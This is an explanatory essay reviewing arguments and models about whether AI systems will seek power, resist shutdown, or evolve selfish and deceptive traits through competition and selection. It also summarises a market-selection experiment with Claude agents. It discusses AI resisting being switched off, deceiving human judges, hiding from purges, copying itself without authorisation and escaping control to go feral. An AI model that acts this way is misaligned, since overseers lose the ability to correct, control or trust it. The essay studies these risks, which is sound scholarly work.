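Gallow doubts that step 4 follows from step 3. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the money. An agent deciding whether to gather resources must likewise consider what it would give up, and what would happen if it failed. If an AI's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources makes the person wait longer.

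In the small shutdown example, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and resisting shutdown costs 0.25, the chance that staying on is best falls from 75% to about 50%. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so people who say this are assuming knowledge of the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

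Gallow's main argument doesn't depend on this doubt. Gallow grants that an agent called Sia gets its desires at random, and asks what Sia would then be likely to choose. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The three-in-four result applies when Sia can choose again later. Suppose instead that Sia stays on and one of the three outcomes is then selected at random, each with equal probability. Staying on is then worth the average of three random values, and if the distribution is symmetric, this average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it. If Sia can pick the outcome itself, the probability that it prefers staying on rises to three in four.

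Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but does not regard it as a general bias towards survival, resources or power. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts with predictable results. In an example with three acts, Sia picks the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. This preference for predictability could even count against survival, because a very disruptive agent might make the future harder to predict by surviving.

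Tarsney partly answers Gallow on survival. An agent that stays on can usually choose to do nothing, in which case events unfold about as they would have if it had shut down. Staying on therefore keeps the prospect that shutdown offers and adds others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an act that expands its prospects in this way. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

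In those cases there may be no answer to which choice gives more power. Suppose there are four outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will prefer to rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the boost, since it gives a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose in all such cases.

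Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Seeking such power would then serve almost every goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out options such as a quiet life, so the theory predicts much less. An AI's abilities and surroundings therefore matter as much as its goals. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and accepts that their values might make them averse to power.

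The claim that an agent will protect its final goals is also in dispute. Gallow finds some support for it. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but a machine that chooses actions by predicting how much coffee will result might still protect its goal, because it would predict less coffee if someone were about to reprogram it to make tea.

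### Would a capable system pursue one goal blindly?

Pinker has also argued that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and understand what people mean. On this view, a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough not to wreck it by taking one instruction literally. Thorstad makes a similar point about balancing goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of them, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument that an AI will want *some* power also doesn't show that it will want enough to disempower everyone, just as wanting a monthly salary doesn't imply wanting permanent control of humanity.

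Russell once imagined a machine that gives every human tumours in order to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad tested a version of this scenario on the language model GPT-4o. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting people. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives. This is evidence that language models understand requests far better than the crude optimisers in older thought experiments, but it is weak evidence of how they would act, because the model risked nothing by giving the decent answer. Experiments that threaten models with shutdown, or give them an opportunity for blackmail, test conduct more directly.

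Pinker's argument also conflicts with a premise he shares with Bostrom, that intelligence doesn't supply goals. If so, it doesn't supply the weight that human welfare should get either, though it may well improve a machine's skill at balancing goals. A machine could understand perfectly what its owner meant and still act on a different goal. So Pinker's reassurance depends on whether training produces the right concerns in the right proportions.

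In the 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun argued on more practical grounds that a coffee-fetching robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If a machine did behave badly, he argued, people could add terms to its objective, much as laws and education correct people. He also thought that machines would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialised defensive AI would beat a general one with similar computing resources.

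Zador, LeCun's co-author on the Scientific American article, questioned whether killing people would be a good strategy for the robot. People might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so attacking them could stop the robot from fetching the coffee. He added that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

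LeCun compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which he thought no one would have a reason to build. Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and Facebook, where LeCun worked, soon came up as an example. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction of a mistake, while Russell saw it as proof that competent people had put a bad objective into a very powerful system.

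Russell's example refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to protect itself, and LeCun's safeguards do not change that. LeCun is right that the example does not show that anyone would build and release such a machine. His reply is weakest where it relies on correcting objectives later. Correction worked at Facebook because the software could not resist it. By Omohundro's argument, a capable agent would have a reason to resist, unless its designers had already solved that problem.

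The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's existence. Bengio also raised a worry that bears on the misuse claim: somebody might leave out existing safeguards through foolishness or greed for power, and this could do great harm well before any machine is superintelligent. When LeCun asked about the brakes, he assumed that everyone who builds a powerful AI will want them.

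### Are a program's goals too narrow and brief?

Boudry's contrast between animal drives and machine targets is also an objection to this theory, which in Boudry's view depends on using one word, "goal", for both. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. Boudry also cites Drexler's observation that one AI product may combine dozens of models, which start up for a brief task and coordinate "with no persistent, unified entity". It isn't clear which part of such a product would want to survive.

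Drexler (2019) had developed this picture at length years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes a future in which highly capable AI consists of many services, such as translation and engineering design, and agents are just one kind of product. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would lead to shared instrumental goals, but argues that some would not, and that systems with bounded goals could provide all the services people need. On this view, people could have most of the benefits of very advanced AI without building anything like Bostrom's agent.

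The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI drives as "useful and predictive" and notes that people inside leading AI companies talk this way too. Boudry replies that the real question is whether any single system's goals are coherent enough for us to treat it as one agent. Predictive success is relevant to that question, because if describing a system as pursuing a goal lets us predict how it will get around new obstacles, then it behaves as the theory assumes, whatever it is made of. A company, for example, can pursue profit for decades even though its teams are temporary and its people replaceable.

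Even a narrow, temporary goal can give a machine a reason to protect itself. A robot fetching one cup of coffee has a reason to avoid being hit by a truck, even if it will finish in ten minutes. But such a goal doesn't give it a reason to gather power for years ahead. Boudry and Drexler therefore have a strong case against expecting today's systems to hoard resources or plot over decades, but a weaker one against expecting a system to resist interference in the middle of a task.

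The tasks are also getting longer. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents already pursue goals over short but growing periods, and will soon have fairly stable goals over long ones. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to run into obstacles and more reason to plan around them, though it is still not a lasting drive.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) states that suitably strategic and intelligent agents, engaged in suitable kinds of planning, would by default have incentives to gain and keep power. Drexler's services might not meet those conditions, but an AI told to make as much money as possible and then left running comes much closer.

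### How instrumental rivalry would differ from an evolved drive

LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is also a prediction that an agent competing only for the sake of a goal should stop when competing no longer helps. After the delivery, the robot has no reason to avoid the off switch. It should not fight a rival for something useless to the task, and it should share if sharing would get the coffee there sooner. A born hawk in the evolutionary models, by contrast, keeps fighting even after the prize has lost its value.

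An AI whose goal has no natural end, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, might never stop competing for resources like electricity. Even an AI with a limited goal might keep gathering resources to make success slightly more certain, if its designers gave it no reason to stop.

The theory also gives no reason to expect spite, meaning a willingness to accept a loss just to make someone else worse off. Nor does it give a reason to expect an AI to want high rank for its own sake, or to favour its own kind when an outsider would be more useful. People often do these things even when it hurts their other goals. A purely instrumental competitor would let a beaten rival go if the rival posed no further threat, and would abandon another AI as readily as it would a human.

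Some instrumental behaviour could look very similar to behaviour produced by evolved drives. An agent might punish a rival to deter others, or build a reputation because people cooperate with those they respect. Copies of an AI that share a final goal might help one another in a way that resembles group loyalty. As with self-preservation, researchers could tell the difference by removing the benefit and seeing whether the behaviour continues. If an AI still used resources to harm a defeated rival when it had nothing to gain and nobody to deter, its other goals could not explain this. A history of selection among AIs, or something the model had learned from people, would be a more likely explanation.

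## Theory of selection: could AI systems themselves evolve selfish traits?

Natural selection is the best-understood source of creatures that go on fighting when they have nothing to gain, and it can work without biology, but it is left out of most debates about dangerous AI. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds this strange, because selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while the theory of instrumental goals rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and wanting are connected. The motive claim assumes that AI systems have no history of selection, though some researchers think they are already acquiring one.

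### Three conditions that companies might meet

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states them in a form that fits machines as well as animals:

- *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
- *Retention*: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: different variants spread at different rates.

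Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies, and between armies, will meet all three conditions. Each buyer wants an agent suited to its own work, so agents will vary. Developers build new versions out of old ones, or at least reuse the data and methods that worked, so later agents will resemble earlier ones. And some designs will sell better than others. An AI doesn't have to reproduce for this to happen, because a rival firm that imitates a successful design also passes on its traits. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through a competitor's product.

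Meeting the conditions shows only that some traits will spread. Hendrycks adds that these will tend to be *selfish* traits, meaning that they help an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered. This makes the mother ready to mate sooner, which helps the male spread his genes even if he doesn't know it. By the same definition, an AI that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no aim that concerns the worker. A dishwasher that replaces a kitchen hand and sells well would seem to qualify too. So all AIs could be selfish in this sense and the motive claim could still be true, because it is about standing motives.

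But the argument also predicts behaviour that looks more like a drive. Suppose a company runs two AIs. It can switch one off at any time, but its daily operations have come to depend so heavily on the other that switching it off would halt the business. When the company cuts costs, it drops the first AI and develops later versions from the second. After many such rounds, most AIs would be hard to switch off, even though nobody chose that trait and no AI planned it. An AI that only seems useful has a similar advantage over one that admits its mistakes.

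Hendrycks also imagines one firm that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents behave alike on most days, but when an undetected crime would be profitable, the second agent earns more, and competition favours firms that use agents like it. People choose the weaker rule in this example, so it is closer to misuse than to an AI acquiring motives of its own.

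Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in animals would protect people from such AIs. Hamilton's rule suggests one reason. Two copies of an AI are as closely related as two things can be, so selection could favour one making sacrifices for the other, but neither is related to any human. Repeated dealings would help people only while people could offer something an AI couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

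Hendrycks cites the progression from Deep Blue to AlphaZero to language models as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models surprised their makers with abilities nobody had planned. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show AIs becoming more selfish. Nobody has suggested, for example, that AlphaZero tries harder to survive than Deep Blue did.

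### How quickly a trait could spread

George Price, who analysed the snakes' contests with Maynard Smith, also devised an equation for how the average of any trait changes between generations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a version that comes to this:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average change in *z* between parents and their copies

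Here *z* is the trait, *f* is an individual's fitness and *F* is the average fitness of the population. The covariance, called the *selection term*, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies than average. The other term covers any change to the trait during copying, weighting each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to switch off, and this raises their fitness from 1.0 to 1.2. Out of 100 agents, the 50 with the trait leave 60 copies and the other 50 leave 50. The trait's share rises from 50% to 60 out of 110, or about 54.5%, and this gain of 4.5 percentage points is the selection term. After ten generations there are about 6.2 (1.2<sup>10</sup>) agents with the trait for every one without it, so their share is 86%.

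Now suppose that developers dislike the trait and discard many of the agents that have it, which cuts their fitness to 0.6. The 50 agents leave 30 copies, and the share falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, in one generation. After ten generations it is below 1%. The equation is the same in both cases, and it would be the same if a drought, a market or a breeder set the fitness.

Developers can also act through the second term, by retraining the copies. If the trait keeps its 20% advantage but retraining removes it from one in ten of the new copies that inherit it, the 60 copies become 54 and the share slips to 49%. The share eventually settles at 40%, where the losses from retraining balance the gains from selection. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to remove it from at least one in six of those copies.

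The equation doesn't determine whether being hard to switch off multiplies an AI's fitness by 1.2 or by 0.6, and Hendrycks's forecast depends on that number. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this gap soon after the paper appeared, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asks why anyone would reach such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. He wants a model to account for the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least for now, and that few people look for a ruthless assistant. It should also reflect that people can set terms for AIs as an employer does for workers, by tying rewards to results, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

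Cowen has a good case against the probability of doom above 80% that he attributes to Hendrycks, since Lewontin's conditions can't be used to calculate a probability. His two facts are less reassuring than they seem, because an AI can please its users by flattering them, and an employer can tie pay to results only if the employer can see the results. But Cowen was right that the argument needed a model of how people choose.

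### Breeding is selection too

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions define it broadly enough to include dog breeding. Only a narrower kind, blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, tends to produce selfish creatures. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't show that AI systems will develop selfish traits.

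Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are small, and nobody foresees their effects. AI development differs in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system can descend from many others. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Digital copying is so accurate that it is unclear where useful errors would come from, unless someone introduces them on purpose. For them, the most important difference is that people with some understanding of the product decide which versions survive.

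These departures don't all make AI safer. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. It might therefore evolve much faster than any animal.

Biologists usually call a species *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. By analogy, AI is domesticated if people control how it is copied and selected. Boudry and Friederich argue that all existing AI was domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop, approve and release. People still broadly control selection, but AI now supplies much of the variation they select from, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code.

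Domestication can reverse the usual effect of selection. People have made many dog breeds meek and obedient by killing dogs that attacked humans or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions still hold because the dogs vary in temperament, temperament is heritable, and gentler dogs leave more puppies. In terms of the earlier example, the breeder has set the fitness of aggression at 0.6.

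But fighting dogs are domesticated too, and people bred them to be so vicious that they can endanger even their owners. Boudry and Friederich apply this to an army that keeps and improves whichever AI is most lethal. Such an AI would be fully domesticated, because people would control its reproduction, and dangerous for the same reason. They write that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". This weakens the link between the two claims about AI. If an AI's traits depend on what its breeders want, human control of selection does not remove the danger from hostile breeders, and it gives them a way to produce aggressive AI without programming the aggression by hand.

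### Do markets select for safety?

Companies might breed dangerous AIs without wanting to, because each has to keep up with the others. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel and nuclear power both became safer despite such pressure. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has grown much safer because passengers avoid unsafe carriers and regulators punish them. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

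These are good counterexamples to the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous. They also show how much the result depends on who gets hurt. When a plane crashes, the dead include the airline's customers, and everyone knows which airline it was. If an AI harms people who never bought it, or the harm is hard to trace, customers have little reason to punish the seller. Boudry and Friederich condition their own conclusion on consumers, regulators and courts favouring safety.

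They admit two further differences. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI could fail in countless ways. Also, nobody fully understands how a large AI works inside. They answer the first point by arguing that an AI with many uses also faces many tests, so many people will select against its faults. They answer the second by comparing AI developers to farmers, who bred plants for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is fair but not wholly reassuring, because breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Their reply still holds up well on the narrower question of whether AI would develop a drive to dominate, since an accidental poison is a different kind of fault.

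The reply no longer holds if AIs escape human control. An AI *goes feral* when it copies itself and competes for resources such as computing time and money without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems competing like this for many generations would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that somebody will set up such a competition deliberately or release AIs into one by mistake.

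They also consider AIs that escape human control but plan their own evolution. Such AIs would have no reason to rely on blind selection, since they could design their successors with foresight. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be Darwinian, but the AIs' foresight would not protect people, because they might design their successors to serve their own aims.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken the breeder?

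Boudry disputes a warning about *evolvable AI* that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in PNAS in April 2026. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. These correspond to domesticated and feral AI, respectively. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators will need a measurable line between the two scenarios.

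Both sides agree that ecosystems of programs produce selfish behaviour. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes one of the biologists' examples, a digital world called Tierra in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there, followed by parasites of the parasites, without anyone selecting for them. This refutes any version of the motive claim that ties selfish behaviour to biology. However, the programs were safely confined, and their designers had built them to replicate.

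The dispute is mainly about breeding. The three argue that animal breeders chose traits, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, that did not affect whether people could control the animal. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports their view that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry quotes them as saying that this selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

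Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have spent decades selecting for ability. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He concludes that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability in one field can grow without any wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about general ability. A chess program has no information about its operators, the computer it runs on or the test it is taking, and getting better at chess won't provide any. A general-purpose AI can learn about all of these. The biologists' argument also requires only that greater intelligence makes breeders' mistakes harder to notice and correct, whatever those mistakes are. It can hold even if intelligence doesn't itself create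 a wish to escape.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that as AIs become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour are poor at revealing rare catastrophic failures. An AI that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 of a set of independent tests. If people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

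In a later essay, Boudry accepts that this is a risk but replies that breeders have always judged dogs by their behaviour too. The comparison works for ordinary temperament but not for rare faults, because a dog with a rare fault harms a few people and has a few litters, while a developer can run a million copies of a faulty AI within hours of approving it.

#### Many breeders, good and bad

In the passages that Boudry quotes, the three also object that people no longer control AI from one place. When a company releases open weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, which they say looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry points out that thousands of independent farmers produced the medieval varieties of crops, and that breeders with different tastes will pull AI in different directions. He is right that spreading control among many breeders does not remove it. But their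 varied tastes offer less protection if one line can spread on its own, because a single breeder could then be enough to start it.

The biologists add that even if a company selects for obedience, websites might then select for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that these harms come from human intentions, just as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit, and have nothing to do with blind evolution.

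This answer moves much, but not all, of the danger from misalignment to misuse, which favours the misuse claim. A firm that keeps whichever chatbot its customers use longest may never intend to harm anyone, or even notice that the chatbot it keeps encourages customers' delusions. People make every selection in this case, yet the result is a trait nobody asked for, like the aggression that came with better egg-laying in quail.

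#### Deception without a motive

The biologists say that language models already show skill at deception, and that hidden faults can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry attributes much of the apparent deception to storytelling. He argues that showing deception had *evolved* would require evidence that deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations. Instead, he sees developers retraining models that behave deceptively, which lowers the fitness of the trait.

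In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich had already argued that an AI that hides its selfishness from breeders must be selfish to begin with, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selfish motives originate in scheming, but it doesn't cover deception that arises without a motive. For example, some moths have wing markings that mimic eyes because ancestors with such markings survived more often, not because the moths plan to fool birds.

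Boudry overstates the contrast between the same moth and AI, arguing that the future numbers of the moth's genes depend on its trick, while nothing about a released model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. A model that users like gets more use, and its developer has reason to carry its methods, and sometimes its outputs, into the next model. If some users like it because it misleads them, the misleading behaviour can spread in the same way. This feedback is slower and less direct than in moths, and developers can interrupt it.

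Müller and colleagues argue that the leverage an AI gains from deception, whatever the deception's source, could help it gain the ability to replicate with variation. Deception could then help bring about the ecosystem scenario, even if it did not arise from that scenario.

#### How near and how bad is feral AI?

Müller and colleagues quote a published letter by Boudry that calls their estimate of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". They respond that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, and appeal to the precautionary principle to address the remaining uncertainty.

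Natural selection requires more than copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without mutating, and so hardly evolve. A feral AI would also start with the tendencies its developers had given it. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still behave much like pets, because people shaped their ancestors. How long an escaped AI would keep behaving well depends on whether that behavior helped or hindered its spread.

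Trying to exterminate a feral AI could make matters worse. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the biologists' warning that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is good at hiding. A purge deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders, and both kinds then multiply at the same rate. The good hiders' share rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one purge, 71% after two and 99% after three.

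Boudry accepts this argument and thinks feral AI will plausibly appear one day, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a parasite depends on its host, while a feral AI would depend on people only for as long as they ran the power stations and repaired the computers. A threat can also be grave without ending in extinction. The biologists point to rabies, a simple virus that manipulates far more intelligent mammals, and Quillette notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

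### When AIs design their own successors

One of the biologists' examples falls between breeding and escape. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for writing software, picks a program from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite it, and tests the new version. The biologists think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still domestication, because people wrote the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce. He is right if domestication is defined by control of reproduction, but people now supply only the selection, because the machine generates the variation itself.

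Harris built a mathematical model of this arrangement. Each AI designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each AI's successors get. That allocation is the AI's fitness. The model therefore includes human choice, the first of Cowen's two ingredients, but leaves out contracts. Because one redesign can change almost everything about a program, Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. A population moves outwards along the branches and never returns to an earlier design.

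#### Why fitness need not rise

Without mutation, selection can only raise average fitness or leave it level. By the Price equation, average fitness grows in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. Animals come fairly close to this because their mutations are small. But when AIs design their own successors, a successor may be nothing like its parent, and the resulting change in fitness can outweigh the gain from selection. In the simplest case, each AI designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. Selection then has no variation to act on, and fitness can fall towards zero.

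A strong AI can also lose to a weaker one that designs better successors. Suppose AI *A* has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.5, while AI *B* and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. If each starts with one copy, *A*'s line has size 3 after one generation, 1.5 after two and 0.75 after three. *B*'s line has size 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, so it is larger by the third generation. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its *lineage exponent*, and proves that a line's share of the population shrinks toward zero if its exponent is lower than that of the whole population.

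#### What locking adds

Under a condition that Harris calls *locking*, if there is an upper limit to fitness, the average fitness of the population converges on the highest value that any line can reach or approach. Locking requires every AI to have at least some fixed chance, say 5%, of producing a locked copy of itself, which performs as well as the original and from then on produces only identical copies. A good design then can't disappear merely because its inventor went on to design bad successors.

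The locked copies preserve past successes, and the best of them outgrow the rest. If two locked lines start with equal numbers, one with a fitness of 2 and the other 1.5, the first will outnumber the second by about 18 to one after ten generations. Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which each AI has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. That sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness may keep rising and falling.

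The upper limit also matters because, without it, a new design can be so successful that it outnumbers every older line and then fills much of the population with failures. This can happen repeatedly. Even with a limit, high average fitness would offer little protection if a single badly behaved AI could cause a catastrophe.

#### Selecting for the wrong thing

Locking makes selection good at maximising whatever people reward, which may not be what they want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a similar result by another route. In their model individuals choose between two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, a line grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members choose it, because a line that always bets on one action dies out when the other succeeds. Let *p* be the true chance of success and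 *q* the share of members who choose that action. The growth lost in each generation is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If the agents test new versions of themselves against a faulty standard that calls for a 50% share, they will approach 50%, and their measured performance will keep improving while the line grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Testing more versions only gets them to 50% sooner. In this model, natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes. But it favours whatever makes the line grow, which need not be good for people. This model and two companion models that Lo and Zhao cite begin to meet Cowen's demand for models. One companion model covers an AI's choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule, and the other covers when selection in mixed populations of humans and AIs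 favours behaviour that helps humans.

Harris applies his model to deception. Suppose human judges score AIs, and an AI's fitness is the sum of what it gets from real ability, up to 10, and what it gets from misleading the judges, up to 5. The highest possible fitness is 15, and an AI can reach it only by being as able and as deceptive as possible. With locking, the population converges on that maximum, even if the AIs don't want anything. An honest AI with the same ability has a fitness of 10, so the deceptive line multiplies 1.5 times as fast in each generation and outnumbers the honest line by almost 58 to one after ten generations.

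Harris suggests selecting AI systems with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This removes the pressure to deceive human judges, but an AI may still exploit a flaw in the test, so the winners may not be useful.

The model is very simple, as Harris stresses. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances, borrow each other's code or react to what people do. It also treats ability and deception as independent, although a more able AI would probably deceive better. The most important assumption is that deception helps an AI leave more descendants. If judges stop every AI they catch lying from leaving descendants, the deceptive line in the example loses its advantage once they catch more than one liar in three, and selection then favours honesty by the same mathematics. However, the remaining liars will be the ones the judges are worst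 at catching.

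## Experiments that put AI agents under scarcity and selection

We can't tell from theory alone whether deceptive AIs would leave more descendants than honest ones, but researchers can build a small simulated world, decide what agents must do to survive in it, and see which ones remain. They can also make food scarce and see whether the agents fight.

Selection could have caused the results of such an experiment only if the agents meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents may also compete simply because they were instructed to win, in which case different instructions should produce different behaviour. Another possibility is that a language model is continuing a familiar kind of story, such as one about starving castaways, as a human writer would. In that case, describing the scene differently should change the behaviour even if the stakes stay the same.

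### Selection when no agent is trying to win

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed so that selection could change the population but agents could not gain an advantage through strategy. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

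Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, it wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement.

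Most of the original agents could not last long. They got about 37% of the answers right but needed 80% to break even in the first market, so they lost an average of 215 units per round there. In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the initial average, lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no money in it. The averages changed as follows between the first round and the last:

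| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents could not have been aiming at these results, because they did not know the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and received no feedback. Claude, which rewrote the prompts, did not know the rules either. Yet late prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the second market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

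The experiment included a neutral condition because rewriting can change a population even without selection. If Claude tends to add careful advice whenever it rewrites a prompt, each generation of prompts will be more careful than the last. In the neutral runs, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. In terms of the Price equation, this removes the selection term and leaves the average change during copying.

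Accuracy in the neutral runs rose to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Accuracy ended significantly higher in the market with fines, at 94%, and significantly lower in the market with token charges, so selection explains the collapse under token charges and part of the improvement under fines. It probably explains more of that improvement than the gap between 67% and 94% suggests, because each run with fines replaced only about 19 agents, compared with about 48 in each neutral run, which gave rewriting fewer chances to help. Selection doesn't clearly explain why answers grew longer in the market with fines, because they also grew longer in the neutral runs.

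### Correlated traits

The fall in accuracy to 10% is the most important result, because accuracy had no direct effect on survival in that market. It fell because accuracy and length are *correlated traits*, which change together under selection because they share a cause. Claude does long multiplication more reliably when it writes out the steps, so an agent that writes less usually gets fewer answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was about as strong in the neutral runs as in the markets, so the markets did not create it.

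In the Price equation, the selection term for accuracy is negative whenever the agents that leave the most copies are less accurate than average, whatever the reason for their success. Similarly, quail became more aggressive as breeders selected for eggs.

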